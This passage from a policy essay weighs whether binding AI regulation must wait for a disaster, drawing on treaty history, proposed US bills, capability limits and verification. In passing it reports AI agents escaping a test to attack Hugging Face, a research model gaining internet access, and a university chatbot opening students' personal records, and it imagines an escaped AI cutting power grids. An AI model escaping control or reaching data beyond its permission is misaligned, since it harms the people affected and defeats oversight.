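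An agreed limit needs an agreed measure, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. To calculate it, a tester records the probability *p* that the model gave each actual next word, averages −ln *p* over the whole text, and takes the exponential of the result. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

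The proposal was vague on points that a rule has to settle. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that it did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Altman and Brockman said that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", which was their main argument for shared rules.

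*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published the same day, outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a managed pace at the frontier. Anthropic also took some steps on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. It is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

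People disagree about how much the 14 days are worth. Parekh (2026) points out in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei himself wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, so investors evidently did not expect it to cost the company much. The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the sequel in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He had compared the first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon, and he now put the speed nearer 85. If six more generations of models led to a dangerous level of ability, as he supposes they might, the 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks. In his review of the five principles, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found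 it frustrating that Amodei asserted a good outcome for AI without arguing for it.

Anthropic answered OpenAI's proposal on 4 December. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to work together, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. The measure is also easy to game, because a laboratory could keep its text prediction below the limit and improve its models through more reinforcement learning instead. The exchange resembles the early stage of arms control, when rivals argue about what to count, though the companies have at least begun to disclose their figures.

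### Washington, Beijing and London

None of the proposals in Congress had become law by 4 December 2026. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares the three main ones in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Sponsor | Main difference |
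|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Requires approval before an advanced model is released |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on the growth of capabilities |

The third comes closest to what Amodei asked for, but it is only a draft, and most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

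For now, American companies' binding duties at home come from the states. California's 2025 law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York and Illinois have passed their own laws.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI twice in three months. In September, during Xi's state visit, they agreed to share information on AI dangers, and the White House announced a hotline for reporting incidents. When they met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. In China's account, reported in Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), AI should remain "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, added that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any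 written statement from the talks.

Of these results, only the hotline commits anyone to do something. It resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 and the duty governments accepted in 1986 to report nuclear accidents. Early warning requires little of either side and helps both. The American and Soviet governments set up their hotline after coming close to nuclear war, whereas the American and Chinese governments acted after a few incidents that hurt nobody. The new hotline is still a political commitment, and either president could drop it.

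Britain wants something broader. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that Burnham, prime minister since July, would seek a global agreement when Britain chairs the G20, the group of the largest economies, in 2027. The proposed "Manchester Compact" would ask for human control, incident reporting and independent safety checks. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) stresses that the plan needs the United States and China, both G20 members. Neither has accepted it. Even if they do, a compact between leaders would be a statement like Bletchley's unless governments later turned it into a treaty.

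### Harm, alarm and capability

The events of these four years can be sorted by what made people respond to them.

| Event | Harm at the time | Main reason for the response | Binding law that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Little | Visible capability, then expert alarm | New chapter in the EU AI Act |
| Mythos, 2026 | Little | Visible capability | None yet |
| Hugging Face incident, July 2026 | Minimal | Expert alarm about stronger systems | None yet |
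| Research model's internet access, September 2026 | None reported | Alarm inside the company | None yet |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks, autumn 2026 | Services offline | Harm done | None yet; British cybersecurity law planned |
| AI speeding up AI research, 2026 | None | Visible capability and expert alarm | None yet |

Only the cyberattacks drew a response mainly because of the harm they caused, and that response is the narrowest on the list. The more ambitious ideas, such as speed limits and agreed ceilings, came from people who had seen what unreleased models could do. The army doctors of 1864 argued from wounds they had already treated, whereas the experts of 2026 were mostly arguing from a trend. Many of these experts work for the companies they want governments to regulate.

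The two kinds of reason are hard to separate in practice. Burnham raised the cyberattack on the pensions ministry in the same hearing where he quoted the AI Security Institute's letter. The institute had written that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, though this was "highly uncertain", and that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much stronger systems. The cyberattack made it easier for a politician to warn about the future, although it had nothing to do with an AI escaping control.

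## Does AI need a disaster first? The arguments

### Waiting for very nasty things

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, told RTÉ News that a Geneva Convention for AI would come only after very nasty things had happened. He was talking about "battle robots", which he expected to make it easier for rich countries to attack poor ones. Earlier in the interview he described a larger fear, that AI will become much more intelligent than people and take over, and put the chance of that at 10 to 20 per cent. Nobody could write a treaty after such a takeover, so his comparison can apply only to smaller disasters.

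The history of chemical weapons, his example, only partly supports him. Governments banned gas shells before the gas attack at Ypres, and took 78 years after it to agree on a full ban. At that pace, a disaster this year would lead to a full ban on AI weapons early in the next century.

Hinton attributes the lack of agreement to competition between big technology companies and between countries, according to an opinion article in the Kyiv Post. A disaster would not necessarily end that competition. TechBriefly (2026) reported in June that Hinton, who had argued for years for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, had become more open to military uses of AI because "Ukraine is surviving because of drones". The war is the sort of event he had expected to bring rules, but it made him less sure about a ban.

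Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that the head of one AI company had privately called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. Russell did not name him, and nobody else can check the remark. But the treaties that followed Chernobyl dealt only with warning and assistance. If governments responded to an AI accident in the same way, they would agree to warn and help each other when another happened, which is less than the executive seems to have expected.

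Some campaigners have openly hoped for a warning shot. One is the journalist John Sherman, whose appointment the Center for AI Safety announced in *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*. He has said he hoped something bad would happen that was undeniably caused by AI. Other campaigners find this callous and doubt it would work, because an AI accident is likely to confuse people who have no idea what it would mean. The response to Dunant's book in 1862 supports their doubt. Most readers sympathised and did nothing, while Moynier, who knew how charity congresses worked, saw what to do with it.

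### A shock that changes little

In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a useful warning may never come. They point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. Its early misbehaviour looks minor or happens only in a laboratory test, and its developers have reasons to play it down. Each later incident is only a little worse than the last, so none seems very newsworthy.

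They also expect people to draw the wrong lesson from a visible disaster, because a relatively weak system would probably cause it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say that the real danger was bad people and that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. The companies might be partly right, which would make their argument harder to resist.

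Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is COVID-19. Before the pandemic, biosecurity experts already worried about accidents in research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Many scientists could not rule out that a laboratory accident had started the pandemic. Even so, by August 2025 there was still no worldwide ban on the riskiest experiments, although the United States was moving to end public funding for them. Yudkowsky and Soares think the dispute over the virus's origin may even have made a ban harder to achieve, because the subject had become partisan.

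In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares described the response to AI's warning signs so far as a collective shrug, but that description does not fit 2026. Anna August's *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (2026) lists what followed. The Vatican and more than 200 Nobel laureates called for a global slowdown in July, and over 3,000 economists and others signed a warning about the labour market. By late September OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The public response was larger than Yudkowsky and Soares expected, but their doubts about governments have held up better, since no binding law has followed.

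Rivalry between states could also keep a disaster from leading to binding law. If a Chinese model caused an accident in America, or the reverse, each government might treat the accident as hostile and speed up its own programme. The scholars in Hatz's review often contrast today's disagreement about AI risk with the unified reaction to Hiroshima. The contrast is fair, but the Baruch Plan failed despite that reaction.

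### Law before the harm

Trabucco concludes in an essay for the Hoover Institution that the law on AI weapons must anticipate catastrophe, because the law falls behind if governments wait for a disaster. Her two historical cases don't support this well. Governments banned expanding bullets after armies had used them in colonial wars, and the chemical weapons treaty she admires followed decades of gas attacks. The cases show that law made after a disaster can be slow and full of gaps, but neither is an example of an early ban that worked. The blinding-laser protocol of 1995 would have been better evidence.

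Her list of obstacles is more useful. Nobody had agreed what an autonomous weapon is. Civilian software can be adapted for war. Rival powers fear that restraint will leave them exposed, and inspectors cannot count algorithms as they counted gas shells. A disaster might reduce the rivalry for a while, but it would not solve the other three problems, so governments lose nothing by working on those beforehand. Experts in Geneva have since agreed on a description of the weapons without a disaster to prompt them.

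Yudkowsky and Soares, unlike Trabucco, argue that the first disaster might also be the last. They begin with industries that learn from accidents. Three astronauts died when the Apollo 1 cabin caught fire in 1967. NASA's engineers understood their machine well enough to identify the probable causes, and six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon did so. Learning this way requires survivors and a machine whose faults they can trace. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a hostile superintelligence would leave no survivors, and that nobody can yet find the faulty part in a trained model. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late when it comes to AI* (2026) makes the same point in its headline.

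The strength of this argument depends on how suddenly dangerous AI arrives. Companies retrain and replace their models every few months, and a system only slightly stronger than the last may well try something harmful and do it badly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 look like an example. Some warning will therefore probably come, but it is less clear whether it will come early enough, since AI is now speeding up its own development.

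The case for acting early does not require certainty that the first disaster would be unsurvivable. Suppose nine out of ten possible first disasters would be survivable and would teach governments how to write a good rule. Waiting would then usually produce better law, but with a one-in-ten risk of an unsurvivable disaster, after which there would be no law. The improvement in the law would have to be enormous to justify that risk.

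People can foresee a danger and still fail to prevent it. Before anyone had built an atomic bomb, the physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade his colleagues to keep their research on nuclear fission secret. Katja Grace, whose study Hatz reviews, found that he had limited or ambiguous success at best. Later, Soviet spies got into the American bomb project despite its secrecy. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz also reviews, concludes that a leading AI laboratory should expect rivals to be close behind, and cannot safely leave its work on controlling AI until just before it builds something dangerous.

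### Antarctica and outer space

Governments have made law for two regions before a disaster. Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959. Seven of them claimed territory in Antarctica, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. In 1952 Argentine sailors had fired over the heads of a British party at Hope Bay, but nobody was hurt. The treaty bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on the continent, and each of the original parties may inspect any station at any time.

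The hardest question for the Antarctic Treaty was who owned the land, and Article IV left it open. No state gives up its claim or has to recognise another's, and none may make a new claim while the treaty lasts. Governments could therefore sign without any formal loss. An international research programme in 1957 and 1958 had also shown that scientists from both sides of the Cold War could work together in Antarctica.

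The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit, military bases on the Moon and national claims to any part of space. It did follow a shock, an American nuclear test in July 1962 that damaged several satellites from 400 kilometres above the Pacific, but the test ban of 1963 had already dealt with that problem. Also in 1963, the UN General Assembly called on states to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, so the treaty mostly turned an existing promise into law.

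The treaty required little sacrifice because it banned almost nothing the armed forces wanted. It permits military satellites and missiles that pass through space on their way to a target. A bomb stationed in orbit offered little that a missile in a silo did not. The Soviet Union later tested a system that would send a warhead into orbit and bring it down before it had completed a circuit, and the American government said this did not break the treaty. Each side mainly gained an assurance that it would not have to match an expensive and rather useless weapon.

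Frontier AI is much harder to govern, because companies have already spent enormous sums on it and the American and Chinese governments both see it as a source of power. But some uses of AI are still more like Antarctica in 1959. No government is known to want software that could launch nuclear weapons without human approval, for example, so governments would give up very little by signing a treaty against it. Agreements of this kind are easy only until somebody finds the forbidden thing useful, as the German army did with gas.

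### The case against early rules

One careful argument against early rules comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), in which the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is new, governments can easily change its course, but they do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the technology is part of the economy, and changing it is slow and expensive.

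Evidence from AI supports the first half of the dilemma. EU lawmakers had to add a chapter on general-purpose models to the AI Act before it had passed, and Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have come too early to be useful. If he is right, a treaty made then would have used up political support that governments need more now.

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, argued in May 2023 that the leading AI companies should agree among themselves to avoid a race to the bottom. "There's no way a non-industry person can understand what's possible," he said (quoted in Fortune, 2023). The companies do know more about their models than anyone else, but the same reasoning would let drug companies approve their own drugs. Later events have also weakened his argument. Britain's AI Security Institute, which is outside the industry, now tests frontier models, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic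 have asked for binding rules because they do not think voluntary ones are enough.

Other critics worry more about fear than about ignorance. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, likens the alarm over AI to the reaction to the pandemic. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) takes Anthropic's warning seriously but objects to its use as a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with China. Entrenchment is a serious risk, because a licensing system that only the richest companies can afford would shield them from competition whether or not it made anyone safer.

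After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them. Some officials had wanted to do so for years, and the attacks gave them an excuse. Yudkowsky and Soares use this example to give hope, because they think politicians might use a small AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence. But it is also a good example of law and policy made in fear, and it should worry anyone who expects good law from a crisis, since people with a bad plan can use a crisis just as well.

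Hinton's reply to opponents of regulation is partly about their motives. At a conference in Geneva in 2026 he said that huge investments were going into persuading the public that regulating AI meant slowing progress, according to Black Belt News Network (2026). That may be true, but it does not answer Collingridge. A better answer is to begin with rules that produce information. August, a professional AI auditor, proposes that companies register frontier models before deployment and report incidents by a fixed legal deadline, and that independent auditors have access to both testing and finished products. None of this requires anyone to slow down, and the information would be useful even if the worst fears proved wrong. If they proved right, the rules would not stop a dangerous model, but governments would hear about it sooner.

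Early rules can be changed later, as the adjustable limits of the Montreal Protocol showed. Most of the damage that critics fear from early law comes from rules that are both detailed and hard to amend.

### Solferino and AI, point by point

The rules of 1864 were easy to keep, but some AI rules demand more than others. A company that reports an accident gives up some privacy, and the American and Chinese presidents have already agreed on a hotline for incidents. Stopping training is harder because a company falls behind its rivals, as Altman and Brockman complained after a pause of eleven days. The comparison with 1864 therefore holds for rules about information but not for limits on development, which the people most worried about AI want above all.

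Reciprocity also came easily in 1864, when each army wanted its own doctors back. With AI, a country that cheats on a pause gains most when everyone else is keeping to it. In an earlier interview, The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, Hinton saw no chance of a pause because he thought China would not stop if the West did. In *Why the world must agree to regulate AI*, the Financial Times columnist Martin Wolf (2026) thinks a pact between the two powers would make everyone feel more secure. They are answering different questions, since a country that will not stop alone may still stop together with its rival, depending largely on whether each can see what the other is doing.

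The victims at Castiglione were easy to see, and Dunant needed no permission to enter a church full of them. August describes an AI incident that was almost invisible. While auditing a university's chatbot, which was meant to answer general questions about things like the academic calendar, she found that it had started opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed the fault, and no rule required them to record it. She knew of it only because the university had hired her. Someone who wanted to write an account like *A Memory of Solferino* about AI would first need access to a company's logs. The EU's duty to report serious incidents would not have helped, because it covers only high-risk systems, does not apply to them until December 2027, and leaves out near misses.

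The governments of 1864 regulated their own armies, whereas private companies build frontier AI. Russell told AFP that letting them "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" was a total dereliction of duty (Fortune, 2026). Treaties can still regulate companies through their governments, as the Montreal Protocol did with chemical manufacturers. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty likewise requires states to authorise and continuously supervise what their companies do in space. Expertise is the greater difficulty. The army doctors who shaped the 1864 Convention worked for the governments that signed it, but most people who understand the newest models work for the companies that a treaty would restrict.

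Surgery and ambulances changed slowly enough for the ten articles of the 1864 Geneva Convention to last 42 years without revision. The Kyiv Post's writer fears that any new treaty on military technology may be obsolete by the time diplomats finish it. This is a good objection to rules that name particular systems or thresholds, but a weaker one to broad wording, since the phrase "other gases" in the 1925 Geneva Protocol covered fifty years of new chemicals. But governments also need time to ratify, and the Council of Europe's AI treaty was still waiting for ratifications long after companies had replaced the models that existed when it was written.

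The 1864 Convention needed no inspectors, but Hatz found that verification is a dominant theme of proposals for international agreements on AI. Software is easy to hide and changes quickly, and the same program may be harmless or dangerous depending on its use. Mauricio Baker, one of the more optimistic scholars in the review, thinks verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if inspectors concentrated on the specialised chips used in training. Few companies make these chips, and large numbers of them need buildings and electricity that are hard to conceal. Girish Sastry and colleagues point out that, unlike uranium, chips give off no radiation for a detector to find, and that a thief can copy a trained model. A limit on large training runs may therefore be easier to check than a limit on what people do with the finished model.

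### Getting ready for an opening

If shocks briefly make it possible to adopt whatever proposals are ready, it makes sense to have good ones ready. People who agree about little else accept this. Barnett and Scher (2025) make the most ambitious proposal of this kind in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and believe that superintelligence built with present methods would probably lead to human extinction. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere if there is ever the political will to do so.

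In practice this would mean knowing where the specialised chips are, being able to check how large data centres use them, and having emergency plans for companies and governments. Barnett and Scher hope that people who do not share their fears will still want the ability to stop, much as people who expect no fire still want an alarm. They themselves think that governments should eventually halt frontier development, possibly for decades. They list about 400 research questions that someone should answer first, and admit that their preferred course is difficult and not a complete strategy.

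Building an Off Switch would itself be a large concession, because China and the United States would both have to let others monitor their data centres. Governments did not accept comparable inspection for chemical weapons until the 1990s, so the plan seems to need in advance much of the political will it is meant to wait for. Research on monitoring chips can go ahead without such an agreement, and so can drafting a treaty.

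Less ambitious preparation has a better record. The IAEA's guidelines sped up the treaties after Chernobyl, and the Tokyo draft gave the diplomats of 1949 a text to improve. The Baruch Plan and the Swiss amendment after Fukushima were also detailed, but both failed. A ready text saves time and reduces the danger of panicked drafting, but it does not persuade a government that expects to lose from it.

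### A week without power

An imagined accident shows how the five conditions might work together. Suppose one January an AI system cuts off the electricity in four European countries, and engineers need a week to restore it. Hospitals run short of fuel for their generators and people die in cold houses. In February 2021, when much of Texas lost power during a winter storm, the state counted 246 deaths. Middle East Monitor's *Don't wait for the blackout* (2026) argues for binding rules now.

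Harm across borders would be obvious from the first day. The other four conditions are less certain to be met, and most of them depend on how the AI came to attack the grid.

In one version, the agents belong to an American company and have escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. The company holds the logs that could prove it, but its staff might not make the connection for days, and its lawyers might advise it to keep quiet, as Moscow did at first about Chernobyl. According to August, OpenAI's teams had seen warning signs for weeks before outsiders knew about the Hugging Face attack. Once the company admitted responsibility, though, nobody could reasonably dispute the cause.

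In the other version, criminals or a hostile intelligence service run a freely available model on their own computers, so no company has the logs. Investigators may suspect AI because the attack was fast and skilful, but they cannot easily prove that the attackers needed it. Governments would blame the attackers and spend money on protecting the grid. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and no treaty followed.

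Weak institutions would be a problem in either case. The EU could demand documents from a company that sells its model in Europe, and the safety institutes could help analyse the attack. But AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, and if the UN called a conference, the delegates would not have years of shared technical work to draw on.

Political alignment would be the hardest condition to meet. The four countries would want action, and even an embarrassed American government might accept a duty to warn others, because it would want the same warning from China. A limit on training would be harder to agree, because the White House would hear that a pause would give China the lead, and might well believe it. After an attack by a hostile state, governments would probably be more willing to accuse one another than to negotiate.

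Solutions exist for the easier half of the problem. The 1986 conventions could serve as a model for notifying other countries and offering help, and Congress has three bills it could amend. Companies and campaigners have outlined limits on frontier development, but there is no agreed measure of capability and no tested way of checking compliance.

On these assumptions, an escaped company system would probably lead to a binding agreement on warning and assistance within about two years, and to stricter national laws in several countries. A treaty limiting how AI companies train their models seems much less likely, with perhaps a one in ten chance. If the attackers were criminals or spies, even the agreement on warning would be doubtful. A law that already required companies to report such incidents quickly would improve the odds in the case of an escaped system, because investigators could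 establish the cause while the power was still out.
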